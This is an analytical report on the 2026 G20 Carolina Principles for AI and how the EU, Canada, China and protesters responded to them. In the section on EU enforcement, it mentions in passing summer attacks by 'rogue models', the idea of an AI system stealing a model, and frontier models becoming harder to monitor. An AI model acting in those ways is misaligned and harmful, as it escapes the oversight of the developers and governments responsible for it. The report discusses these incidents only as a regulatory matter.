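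Lock-in appears only if *s*, the switching cost per user, rises with *N* as suppliers, training courses and record-keeping adapt to the system. Say *h* is 10 and *b* is 4. If *s* is 2, the government should replace the system, since 10 is more than 4 + 2. If *s* later rises to 9, it should keep the system, since 10 is less than 4 + 9, even though the system is just as harmful as before. At that point, a government that follows III.6 perfectly would be right to leave the harmful system in place, but would wish it had acted sooner.

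Other parts of the Principles count against the argument. III.2 leaves room for new rules, III.5 for updated ones, and the sentence on sovereignty for national choices. Ministers also said that the Principles "should be applied in a flexible manner". These passages show that the G20 did not ban new AI laws, but they are weaker evidence against the argument in A Moveable Feed, because changing course can become harder even while a government keeps the right to do it.

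III.5 is the most relevant of these because it recommends a review rather than just permitting one. But it sets no date, and because it covers only deployed technologies, many reviews will begin in the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, when officials know what is wrong but changing it is expensive. A fixed date for reconsidering the Principles would have protected better against lock-in.

### The WTO's 28-year moratorium

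Governments have made a non-binding promise with fixed dates before. In May 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised to keep "electronic transmissions", such as software or films sent over the internet, free of customs duties. According to Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, members meant this moratorium to be temporary and had to renew it at ministerial conferences, roughly every two years. No member could bring a WTO case against another for breaking it.

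World Trade Organization members kept renewing their moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions for 28 years. It lapsed after conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 failed for other reasons, but members restored it in 2001 and 2004. No member ever charged the duties. Indonesia came closest in 2018, when it created a tariff category for digital goods but set the rate at zero.

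The moratorium appears to be what A Moveable Feed warns about, a provisional and unenforceable choice that governments treated as permanent. But Jose thought the practical difficulty of charging the duties probably deterred governments more than the moratorium did. A customs officer would have to decide what had entered the country in a download, when, from where and at what value.

The moratorium's drawbacks also became clear only later. Few products crossed borders digitally in 1998, so it cost governments very little. As digital trade grew, several developing countries came to believe the moratorium was depriving them of tariff revenue and a way to protect young domestic firms. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block its renewal in 2022.

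The moratorium ended in March 2026 at a WTO conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Brazil wanted to extend it by two years, as in the past, and the United States wanted almost five. According to the US trade representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had accepted an extension to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked it. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) described this as the first expiry since 1998, which overlooks the two earlier gaps. WTO members met again in early October but reached no decision, and the moratorium remained lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

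Two governments were able to end the 28-year-old moratorium, which most members wanted to keep, because it had an expiry date. When a group decides by consensus, a single objector can secure the default outcome, which for the moratorium was expiry. The Principles have no expiry date, so an objector could stop the G20 from replacing them but could not end them by blocking a renewal. A later G20 presidency could still let them fall out of use by never mentioning them.

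The moratorium's ban on these duties has outlasted the moratorium itself through other agreements. During the Yaoundé conference, 67 WTO members announced that they would start applying an Agreement on Electronic Commerce among themselves, which includes a ban that Jose expects to be permanent. By May, 23 members had separately promised not to charge the duties to one another. The US government has also obtained commitments in bilateral deals. Jose cites an analysis of American tariff deals with nine trading partners, which found that the United States sought digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other goods. Indonesia agreed in its arrangement with the United States to abolish the tariff category it had created.

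Some of these commitments are also wider than those all members had accepted before. WTO members never defined "electronic transmissions". Some developing countries thought the moratorium covered only the signal that carries a film, while others thought it also covered the film. Both the 67-member agreement and the 23-member statement use the wider meaning. "Where appropriate" in the Principles is at least as vague, and a powerful government could later insist on the reading it prefers.

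This hardening is incomplete. The 67-member agreement remains blocked from recognition as a WTO agreement, and at the October meeting the United States and the European Union disagreed over whether the WTO's director-general could even act as its official custodian, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reported.

The moratorium therefore supports a modified version of the newsletter's argument. Members could reverse the soft agreement, but for many of them the same policy has returned in a harder form, partly through American bargaining power. The comparison with AI is imperfect because imposing a customs duty is a single, visible act, while it would be much harder to tell whether a government had "focused" its new AI rules on novel problems.

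### The 2019 principles and the EU's law

The G20's record on AI is evidence against the claim that soft principles keep governments from considering anything stronger. Its members adopted non-binding AI Principles in 2019, and five years later the European Union, also a member, passed a binding AI law.

This is a fairly easy test, though, because the G20's 2019 principles were about trustworthy AI and did not ask governments to prefer existing law, so the EU had no such commitment to overcome. A better test would be a new AI law from a government that supported the Carolina Principles and had no such law before. The newsletter's writer could also reply that the EU has regulated the risks of AI systems without changing which systems companies choose to build. That reply has some merit, but it makes the argument harder to refute, since even a strict AI law would not count against it.

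The centrist view that the writer describes is a better answer, and the writer never explains why it would fail. On that view, the EU AI Act is one experiment among several, and a thin global agreement leaves room for stricter regional rules. If one region's approach works better, others can copy it. That would protect against lock-in fairly well, provided that governments learn from one another before switching becomes too difficult.

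### Using regulation to choose what gets built

The post's most original proposal is to use regulation as a "design tool". Governments would favour narrower, verifiable systems in fields such as healthcare and public safety. They could also give a lasting advantage to AI that people can interpret, or to companies that don't depend on collecting data in bulk.

A regulator could favor narrow AI systems over general-purpose models without naming any technology. Suppose a medical regulator approves software separately for each use and demands evidence of how it fails. The developer of a system that only reads chest scans has to test one task, while the developer of a general-purpose model has to test every medical use it wants to sell. This gives narrow systems a cost advantage and investors a reason to fund more of them.

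But this is the kind of sector-specific regulation the ministers endorsed in III.1, so premise 4 is too strong. In III.4, the ministers also favour performance-based standards, which let companies meet a regulatory goal through "different technical approaches". A government could set a demanding goal for verifiability and let developers work out how to reach it.

The Principles also include other tools for steering. In II.2, ministers support paying for results where ordinary funding does too little to encourage a particular technical breakthrough, so a government could offer a prize for a medical system that outside experts can check. In II.7, they support public procurement that creates early markets, and a health service would create one by buying only verifiable systems. A school system as large as New York's could do something similar by telling developers which AI tools it would accept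 when its moratorium ends.

The ministers did not recommend a direction, but they came closest in I.5, where they leaned towards industry. They want governments to set research priorities in dialogue with companies and academics, and to align public money with the breakthroughs that commercialisation needs. The companies with the most to commercialise will probably contribute most to that dialogue. A Moveable Feed's criticism is fairer as a prediction that few governments will use these tools to favour other kinds of AI than as a description of what the Principles allow.

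There is a serious case against steering. Arthur's work suggests that a given subsidy is more likely to change the outcome if it comes early, which is also when officials know least about which technology deserves it. Pierson notes that the economist Paul Krugman expected useful interventions of this kind to be rare, because governments cannot identify the winners in advance. Rewarding a property such as verifiability is safer than rewarding a particular design, but it can still go wrong. If a general-purpose model read scans better than any system a regulator could verify, rewarding verifiability would leave some patients with a worse diagnosis.

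### What would have to happen by 2036

The argument is about the next decade, so 2036 is a reasonable date for judging it. It would be proved right only if a government wanted to move to another kind of AI, had a workable alternative, and gave up because of the cost of switching. A hospital system that kept a general-purpose model it considered inferior, because all its records and staff training depended on that model, would be good evidence. The dominance of large general-purpose models in 2036 would not be enough, because they might dominate by being better.

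For the argument to hold, flexible governance would also have to be part of the cause of the rigidity. The best way to test this is to compare countries. If governments that steered early, through procurement or demanding sector rules, ended up with a different mix of AI systems from those that did not, then policy made a difference. If the same few models dominated everywhere, including under the EU's binding law, the cause would more likely be economics than the approach ministers endorsed in Chapel Hill.

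The argument would look wrong if several G20 members passed substantial new AI laws in the early 2030s without great expense, or if a new kind of AI displaced today's models under light rules. Either is quite possible. AI has been changing so fast that predicting ten years on one path requires more evidence than the newsletter offers.

Trade agreements could provide evidence about the Principles themselves much sooner. If American negotiators start offering lower tariffs in return for binding promises to rely on existing sector rules for AI, the Principles will be hardening in much the same way as the ban on digital customs duties. A country that had signed such a promise could no longer ignore the Principles, and would have to weigh any new AI law against the tariffs it might bring.

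## How European and Canadian officials responded

The European Union supported the Carolina Principles nine days after it first used its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act, the most extensive AI law of any G20 member. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president for technology policy, oversaw that enforcement and attended the Chapel Hill meeting. Canada also took part, and within a day its AI minister said the government would continue with its own legislation. The ministers had worded the agreement so that governments could support it and still pursue their own AI rules, although the headlines suggested that the two conflicted.

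### What Virkkunen told reporters

Virkkunen told Bloomberg, in the story carried by The Star, that AI was creating new opportunities and that the EU was eager to boost innovation. She said AI was also creating new threats, including the summer's attacks by rogue models, and that governments should work together on "how we prepare for these kind of risks". She added, "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries." None of her reported remarks criticised the Principles.

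She was disagreeing with Huang, though she did not name him, because preparing for a risk means acting before the harm. Her last remark may explain why the ministers wrote nothing specific about dangerous models. She did not say whether the EU had asked for more.

She went further with Axios, saying that Europe and the United States often end up addressing the same safety concerns. Americans, she said, tend to do it through court cases and state laws instead of one broad statute. "I don't see that this is so like black and white," she said. The Axios headline called AI guardrails "inevitable" for the United States, which is stronger than anything in her quoted remarks.

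In a concession to the EU's critics, Virkkunen also said it was important to simplify EU rules and make the region "easier, simpler, faster" for businesses. Any convergence would therefore involve changes in Europe as well as in America.

### The letters to AI companies

On 1 September, as the G20 meeting opened, the Commission said that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The requests went out a week before the meeting, on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), although the timing of the announcement can make them look like a rebuke to the Americans. Borak (2026) had already reported the figure of more than 30 on 26 August, in *AI companies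 get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and said the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Several reports linked all the letters to the summer's break-ins. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, described two sets of questions. Officials asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models digitally and physically. Virkkunen said the aim was to stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not send this second set to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

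The figure of more than 30 companies belongs to the other set, on copyright. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training data, and many had published little or nothing. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to companies that had not published the summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. So the Commission probably contacted most of these companies about missing paperwork rather than rogue agents.

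The letters were a preliminary step, and the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A company that ignores a letter can expect a second request and then a fine for not replying, Euractiv reported. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order a company to take specific measures.

In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act for general-purpose models, had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. The Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered about their break-ins insufficient. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Office had asked for more information, including the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and what the companies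 had changed since. Officials also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bot Mutiny noted that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins. One reason for doubt is that many of its duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and these models were still in testing. If the doubters are right, even the strictest AI law in the G20 has a gap at the testing stage, where this summer's failures happened.

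### What the AI Act required in September 2026

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and supply information to companies that build on their models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

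These rules apply in stages. The Act came into force in 2024, although Fortune (2026) wrote that it would do so on 2 August 2026. On that day the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Transparency duties began the same day, including telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at an AI-generated image.

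The main high-risk rules did not apply in September. They had also been due to apply on 2 August, but EU lawmakers postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Article 91* page shows that the Act included these amendments by 27 July. One of the postponed duties requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk says this duty will now start on 2 December 2027.

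The postponement meant that in September 2026 the EU was enforcing the part of its law that fits the Principles less well. The delayed high-risk rules depend on where a system is used, which is fairly close to the sector-specific regulation that the G20 ministers recommend. The rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission had begun to enforce, apply regardless of sector.

### Whether American safeguards are converging on Europe's

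Virkkunen's claim is strongest for the most capable models. The Trump administration's voluntary framework already let officials review some of them before release. OpenAI could have declined the review of Astra, but Altman told Axios, "we of course did it".

The United States was arguably ahead of the EU on testing models before deployment and giving trusted partners early access. Virkkunen said the EU was still working on its own "blueprint" for both. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, but not to wait for government approval before release.

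The American government had also taken the harshest single measure. In June it ordered export controls that temporarily barred foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while the Commission had only sent letters.

That order differed from the AI Act's safeguards, however, because it applied only to foreign users. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", Capacity reported. The AI Act sets out duties in advance and applies them equally to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

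The June order also makes it harder to judge how voluntary the American reviews are. A developer can legally refuse one, but it knows that the government recently blocked a competitor's models, and few companies would want to release a powerful model after refusing a review. The largest developers may feel nearly as bound as they would under a statute.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because the White House does not plan to publish the framework. They don't know which dangers the reviewers look for or what happens to a model that does badly. A later president could drop the framework without asking Congress, while changing the AI Act takes EU legislation. The administration also had not yet replaced former President Biden's rule on exporting advanced chips and models, according to Axios' story on divisions in Trump's AI team.

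European rules are less demanding in practice than the contrast between "binding" and "voluntary" suggests. In a November open letter that Uuk summarises, several policy groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the Act's toughest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results. A government could learn more by trying out a model in a voluntary review than by requiring a report that nobody checks.

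Some evidence outside these reviews suggests a shared concern. The G7, which includes the United States, said in a joint ministerial statement that AI "can be misused for malicious purposes". The G7 also called for more coherence in how members assess, report and mitigate AI risks, according to Agence Europe. That is closer to Virkkunen's position than anything in the Carolina Principles, though it is not binding either.

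The EU and the United States show little sign of converging on copyright. The Commission was demanding training-data summaries from more than 30 companies while the US government was arguing in court that training on copyrighted works is fair use. Virkkunen was right that both governments worry about powerful models and want to examine them early. But if "guardrails" means published duties that a regulator can enforce against any developer, the US federal government had adopted very few by September. The state laws and lawsuits she mentioned partly make up for this, but a company's duties then depend on which state it operates in and who sues it.

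### Canada's "own terms"

According to Outlook Business, Reuters reported before the endorsement that Canadian officials were expected to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Karim Bardeesy, a parliamentary secretary who assists Canada's industry minister, represented the country.

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, gave the fuller Canadian response when a reporter asked about American calls to minimise new regulation. "We have observed exactly what the U.S. position was," he said, adding that the government's responsibility was "to protect Canadians on our own terms", according to *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules* (Hemmadi, 2026). The government would go ahead with new privacy and online harms bills and work with governments in Europe and elsewhere.

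Solomon was responding more to the speeches than to the agreement. He declined the advice from Kratsios and the executives that governments write few new rules, but he did not reject the Principles. His examples were also modest, since laws on privacy and online harm cover much more than AI, and a government could pass both without setting up the kind of approval system Sacks opposes.

Canada was more ambitious abroad. On 22 September, Solomon said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international AI safety organisation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). By November, Canada had proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter to EU leaders endorsed the proposal. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor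 risks in the banking system.

Canada evidently did not think that supporting the Principles had committed it to the White House's opposition to new oversight bodies. It was not simply turning away from Washington, since in June it had backed a proposal for an American-led AI coalition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. But it was also looking for other partners. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) describes Solomon's trip to Berlin in early November to promote "AI sovereignty" and closer cooperation with Europeans.

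### The wording that let them sign

The sovereignty sentence and the repeated "where appropriate" gave every government some room. The EU had a further advantage because the G20 ministers prefer "existing legal frameworks" and its AI Act dates from 2024. III.2 limits only "new regulation", and III.3 recommends relying on existing law, which the Commission does when it enforces the Act. If the United States pressed for the Act's repeal, European officials could cite III.3's call for stable and predictable pathways.

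European officials could also point to ChatGPT, which now faces strict rules under the Digital Services Act, as Axios noted. The EU wrote that law for online platforms and search engines. Kratsios recommended much the same method of applying older laws to new technologies, though he probably did not have this law in mind.

Canada's position is slightly weaker because its bills are new. It would have to argue that they fill gaps in current law or update rules that no longer suit the technology. Neither argument is difficult, but the EU does not need to make one for a law it has already passed. The Principles therefore constrain governments that had not legislated by September 2026 slightly more than they constrain the EU, whose AI law Americans criticise most.

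The longer Ministerial Statement gave both governments more room to set their own policies. It uses the phrase "applicable legal frameworks" six times. Ministers said their policies would be "informed by" the Principles, which allows a government to consider the Principles without following them. They also supported "risk-based" approaches, a term the Commission has long used for the AI Act.

On copyright, the G20 mentioned both "prior and express consent" and exceptions to copyright, and left each member to decide through its own legal processes how these apply to AI. It did not adopt Lutnick's position on training, so the Commission could keep sending its copyright letters.

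Ministers also affirmed in the Statement that technical standards and regulations should "avoid creating unnecessary obstacles to international trade", which looks riskier for the EU. The Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to relax its digital rules, as The Star noted, and American negotiators could quote that sentence in support. But European ministers conceded very little by agreeing to it, because it closely follows a rule in the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which already binds the EU.

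## The Chinese critique that the principles serve American technology exports

China supported the Carolina Principles on 2 September 2026. Nine days later, the state web portal China.com.cn republished an article from *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, that described the principles as part of an American export strategy. Its title, *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), translates roughly as "The 'Carolina Principles' conceal America's self-interested calculations". The reprint does not name the author but identifies them as an associate professor at Fudan University's development institute in Shanghai and a researcher at the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG). According to CGAIG, Fudan launched the centre in July 2025 with strong support from the Shanghai government.

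The scholar does not mention that China supported the Principles, and says the United States is still pushing them within the G20 while watching how other countries react.

### Cheap rules at home and open markets abroad

The Fudan scholar starts with American domestic policy. Since 2025 the Trump administration has issued orders to remove barriers to AI and to stop individual states from creating an expensive "patchwork" of AI laws. The scholar thinks the administration wants uniform, predictable and cheap rules rather than no rules at all, because it depends on a few large companies to make the breakthroughs and build the data centres, and those companies want less friction over safety, privacy and copyright. The scholar cites Lutnick's and Huang's remarks at Chapel Hill as signs that the government and the companies now want much the same thing.

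On this account, American companies need access to foreign markets, and low compliance costs there as well as at home, to make their technical lead last. AI has large economies of scale, so a developer that has already paid to train a model earns more from each extra country it can enter without redesigning the product.

In 2025 the White House issued an order on exporting the "American AI technology stack", a package of chips, servers, cloud services, data centres, models and applications for partner countries. The scholar quotes the order as also calling for the worldwide adoption of American AI standards and governance models. In this critique, the Carolina Principles supply the rules that the export package lacked.

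The G20 suited this purpose because, unlike the G7, it includes China, India and Brazil. The United States could win wider acceptance there for its approach, then use the reactions to prepare later deals on AI exports and technical standards. The scholar thinks the United States eventually aims to make its technology and rules the "default option" for other countries.

The scholar is probably right about the motive. The order openly calls for American governance models abroad, as the scholar alleges, and Lutnick had told Axios that promoting the American stack was part of his job. Vivek Chilukuri, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, saw a similar motive. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, reports that he said the administration felt more urgency about keeping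 other countries "within the American tech ecosystem" so that they would not look elsewhere. The scholar describes the United States as expanding its position, but Chilukuri described it as defending that position against increasingly capable Chinese models.

The scholar also argues, much less convincingly, that the Principles were timed for the American midterm elections in November and aimed partly at a domestic audience. Opposition to data centres had spread through several states, AI companies were spending heavily on the campaign, and the administration supposedly wanted to reassure investors. But voters angry about electricity bills had little reason to care about a G20 document, and the G20 calendar explains the timing well enough. The United States holds the presidency only in 2026, and ministers had to finish before the leaders' summit in December.

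### What the ministers agreed about markets

The scholar says little about the wording of the Principles and gets some of it wrong. The article repeats the claim that the Principles oppose new AI regulators. It also says they call for lower regulatory barriers to deploying AI across borders, but none of the 24 aims mentions market access.

The scholar could have found better evidence in the sixth pillar of the Ministerial Statement, on supply chains. The G20 ministers seek to "identify and address unnecessary market access barriers", such as unnecessary data localisation (rules that require companies to store data inside the country) and requirements that companies transfer technology without their voluntary agreement. An American cloud company would gain if governments dropped either. Each government can still judge which of its own rules are unnecessary, but this is the closest the ministers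 came to promising more open markets.

Light AI rules open a market to Chinese companies too, however, making it as easy to adopt a Chinese open-weight model as to subscribe to an American one. Insurance Journal noted that such Chinese models were gaining ground even with companies in the United States. Light rules help American exporters most where American products would outcompete others anyway, which is fairly likely for advanced chips but much less so for models. The Principles could therefore end up helping the competitors that worry Washington.

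### Chip controls and selective openness

The scholar next argues that American openness is selective. The United States promotes light rules abroad but restricts exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. The scholar describes the policy as spreading technology to partners and limiting competitors.

The Chinese critics are right that the United States has for years barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced semiconductors and the equipment to make them. On the day of the endorsement, Lutnick indicated that he saw no reason to ease those restrictions, The Star reported.

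But the American export controls on chips do not contradict the Principles, which mostly concern how governments should regulate technology at home. The ministers did not promise anyone access to chips, and the cooperation in III.9 is "voluntary". A Chinese negotiator could still cite III.6 against the controls, because an export control is a regulatory approach and delays adoption in the country that goes without the chips. American officials would presumably reply that the clause also lets them weigh "other factors", such as national security.

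The US government restricts AI models less than chips. According to The Star, no lasting American rule stops developers from sharing their AI with Chinese customers. In the week of the meeting, a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV criticised Anthropic for not giving China access to its most powerful models. At least some of the selectivity therefore comes from companies' own decisions.

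The June order against Anthropic's models cut off European allies as well as rivals. A government that cared mainly about spreading American technology would not have done that, even briefly. Officials put security ahead of exports in that case, which weakens the claim that an export strategy explains American AI policy. But the allies' loss of access also strengthens the scholar's warning about dependence.

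### Why China supported the text

Chinese reports of what the country's two senior delegates said at Chapel Hill give no reason for the decision. Science minister Yin Hejun said that emerging technologies brought opportunities and challenges, and that China wanted to build AI capacity worldwide and narrow the digital divide. Eastmoney's report on the delegation's trip, *科技部部长阴和俊率团赴美国出席2026年二十国集团创新部长级会议* (2026), mentions a consensus on policy principles for AI and emerging technologies but does not name the Carolina Principles.

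Vice commerce minister Jiang Chenghua called for a global governance system with broad agreement and for the United Nations to be the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The Principles provide neither. Jiang also promoted open source as a way to narrow the gap between countries. China evidently did not think supporting the Principles meant giving up these aims, and the sentence on sovereignty leaves room for them.

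The available explanations are commentators' inferences. In *美國白宮科技政策辦公室（OSTP）與商務部主導提出的《新興技術卡羅萊納原則》*, a commentary published in Taiwan, Chen (陳, 2026) suggested that the Principles matched how China already governs AI, mainly through existing bodies such as its internet regulator. Chen relied on the supposed clause against new AI regulators, though III.1, on existing sector rules, supports a milder version of the claim. China was not opposed to new international bodies, since Shanghai had hosted the July signing of an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

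Chen also thought Beijing wanted to avoid isolation and make the EU look isolated instead. But the EU supported the same text, so it was hardly isolated. China was also willing to stand apart on finance, and could have done the same on AI. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China agreed only in part to a separate statement by G20 finance ministers because it objected to language about trade imbalances and debt. On 2 September, the day of the endorsement, China's foreign ministry said it deeply regretted that the finance meeting had failed to issue a communiqué, as translated in Yuyuan Tantian's *Why China Regrets That This G20 Meeting Failed to Issue a Communiqué* (2026).

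The planned meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump explains at most part of China's support for the Principles. The Star pointed out that China backed them just weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington, with AI expected on the agenda, but did not claim that one caused the other. Lutnick said that American and Chinese officials had talked at Chapel Hill about "how we could work together". A wish for a calm summit may have contributed, but China still objected to the finance text.

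TechRepublic attributed China's decision to "tactical pragmatism", arguing that both countries compete over open-weight models and gain from keeping external limits low. This is plausible if it refers to limits that other governments might impose on Chinese companies, but less so if it means that China generally prefers few rules. Yao (2026) praised the chair's statement from China's World AI Conference because it called for laws, technical monitoring and clear limits on what AI agents may decide. Xinhua, the state news agency, published Yao's piece, *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, in August. Yao Xu is secretary-general of the Fudan centre where the *Global Times* author works.

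I think China more likely supported the text simply because doing so required almost no concessions, though this is also an inference. The Principles are non-binding and protect national sovereignty. The Ministerial Statement also repeatedly uses "human-centric", which is close to Yin's language. The clause on technology transfer echoes an old American complaint about China, but the ministers named no country and objected only to involuntary requirements. The finance statement's concerns about trade imbalances touched Chinese interests much more directly.

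This would also explain how a party newspaper could attack a text the government had just supported. The scholar criticizes the American export strategy, which China never endorsed.

### Access to AI and dependence on its suppliers

The scholar ends by warning developing countries that light rules and ready-made American products may make AI easier to adopt at first, but later leave them dependent on their suppliers. Access to a foreign cloud or model does not give a country its own computing power, skilled people or industry. Yao drew the same distinction two weeks earlier, writing that poorer countries need the capacity to choose, apply and govern AI on their own terms more than they need finished products.

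If a health ministry rents an American model to run its appointment system, the supplier could raise the price or withdraw the model, or the US government could block access, as it did in June. A ministry with its own engineers and computing capacity could switch to another model fairly quickly, but one that had bought only a subscription might have to go back to paper. In this sense, a country is dependent on a service it could not easily replace, even while that service is cheap and works well.

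The ministers took some account of this concern. In III.9, they promote capacity building and "supporting domestic technological capabilities", and they refer to countries' different stages of technological development. The AI Prosperity Objectives affirm the value of investing in connectivity, data and computing resources. In them, the ministers also want students to get access to high-performance computing through industry-funded doctorates, internships and research residencies, to strengthen "national R&D capabilities". So it would be unfair to say they offer developing countries only access.

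But the ministers attached no money, targets or dates to any of this. They also rely heavily on companies to provide the training, including placements with those "leading the development or deployment of AI tools". The largest AI companies are nearly all American. Engineers usually find it easiest to keep using the tools they learned on, so these programmes could increase a country's dependence on foreign products even as they reduce its need for foreign experts.

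The sixth pillar of the Ministerial Statement may matter more. A poorer country can use data localisation and technology transfer to turn a foreign company's sales into local data centres and skills, though both raise prices and can deter suppliers altogether. A government that gives them up needs another way to build an industry. It could use public procurement under II.7, but the ministers want procurement to be competitive, and a young local firm may lose to a large foreign one.

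China's own offer to developing countries is modest. In a July Xinhua report, *让人工智能促进共同繁荣*, Zhou and Li (周 and 李, 2026) wrote that China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or ten per country if 100 countries took part. Chinese open-weight models do more to reduce one kind of dependence, because no government can switch off a copy that a country has already downloaded. The country would still need chips to run the model and would rely on a Chinese developer for the next version. The *Global Times* article does not extend the warning about dependence to Chinese suppliers, though it applies to them too.

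There is little evidence of what developing countries thought of the agreement. Chen reported that some emerging-market representatives, whom he or she did not name, believed its emphasis on intellectual property and supply chains favoured the countries that dominate chips and advanced models. They feared that the gap in computing power would widen. The emphasis on intellectual property and supply chains comes from the Ministerial Statement rather than the Principles.

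At a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in Chengdu in July, an Indonesian official said that countries could fully realise AI's potential only through cooperation, and Thailand's digital minister called for broader capacity building, Zhou and Li reported. Both spoke before the endorsement, and neither criticised American policy. India, Indonesia and South Africa had earlier threatened to block the WTO's ban on digital customs duties, partly to protect young domestic firms, so they might share the scholar's concern. South Africa, the only African country in the G20, could not raise it in Chapel Hill because the United States had not invited it.

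## What civil-society and safety critics said

Hundreds of people protested outside the Carolina Inn, where the ministers met, on the day of the endorsement. None of the protesters whom reporters quoted mentioned the Carolina Principles. Formal statements on the endorsement from civil-society or safety organisations are also hard to find, though a few may have gone largely unnoticed. Most of the criticism from these groups was about data centres, the AI industry or how the United States was running the G20, and some of it came months before the endorsement.

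### The protests outside the Carolina Inn

Estimates of the crowd vary widely, partly because reporters were there on different days. The Reuters report in Insurance Journal described only "a handful" of protesters on Tuesday 1 September. ABC11's *Protesters gather outside Carolina Inn during G20 forum* (2026) reported about 150 on Wednesday. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reported a few hundred. *UNC Students and Activists Protest AI-Focused G20 Event at the Carolina Inn* (Taylor, 2026) and *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) both reported hundreds.

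The crowd included students from the University of North Carolina (UNC), retired staff and local residents. Sunrise UNC, a student group, helped organise the march. The protesters made as much noise as they could to imitate a large data centre, and some of them blocked the street, but the police arrested no one. Some of their complaints were local, such as the university's use of licence-plate cameras and its vagueness about its part in the event.

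Data centres were the main grievance. One student said they pollute air and water, and a UNC graduate said developers promise hundreds of jobs that last only as long as the construction. Kathleen Dalton, a retired faculty member, feared a financial collapse that would wipe out people's pension funds. John Montavon, a former teacher, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that technology could be used well or badly, but he doubted that the people inside should decide how it develops.

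Most of the protesters can't have read the Principles. They gathered at about 10 a.m. on the day the ministers issued the text, and Kratsios hadn't given journalists a copy the day before.

Their complaints still bear on what the ministers agreed. Data centres are part of the "enabling infrastructure" that ministers want widely deployed under III.7, and neither the Principles nor the Ministerial Statement mentions energy, water or pollution. The Statement's sixth pillar also lists "overly burdensome permitting processes" among the market barriers ministers seek to address. Dozens of local governments in North Carolina have adopted moratoriums or tighter zoning rules for data centres, and a developer could quote that phrase against them. Quoting it would help little, because each government decides what counts as overly burdensome.

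The ministers' plan for winning public trust is also poorly suited to these protesters. In III.8, the ministers aim to build trust through digital literacy, education and technical training, which might help people who find AI confusing. But an Economist/YouGov poll that week found that two-thirds of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, and people worried about the local water supply want limits on water use rather than training.

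### What organisations had already said

In late August, before the ministers met, the American consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen criticised OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies that had just signed a letter warning about AI. Its *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused them of "fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards" at the same time.

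Critics have long accused AI companies of hypocrisy. The charge fits Altman, who called worry warranted without asking for strict laws, better than Hassabis, who wanted safety tests that would eventually be compulsory. A company can believe that AI is dangerous and still think a particular bill would do little about it. The charge is fair if a company opposes every enforceable rule, and its lobbying record is better evidence of that than its speeches.

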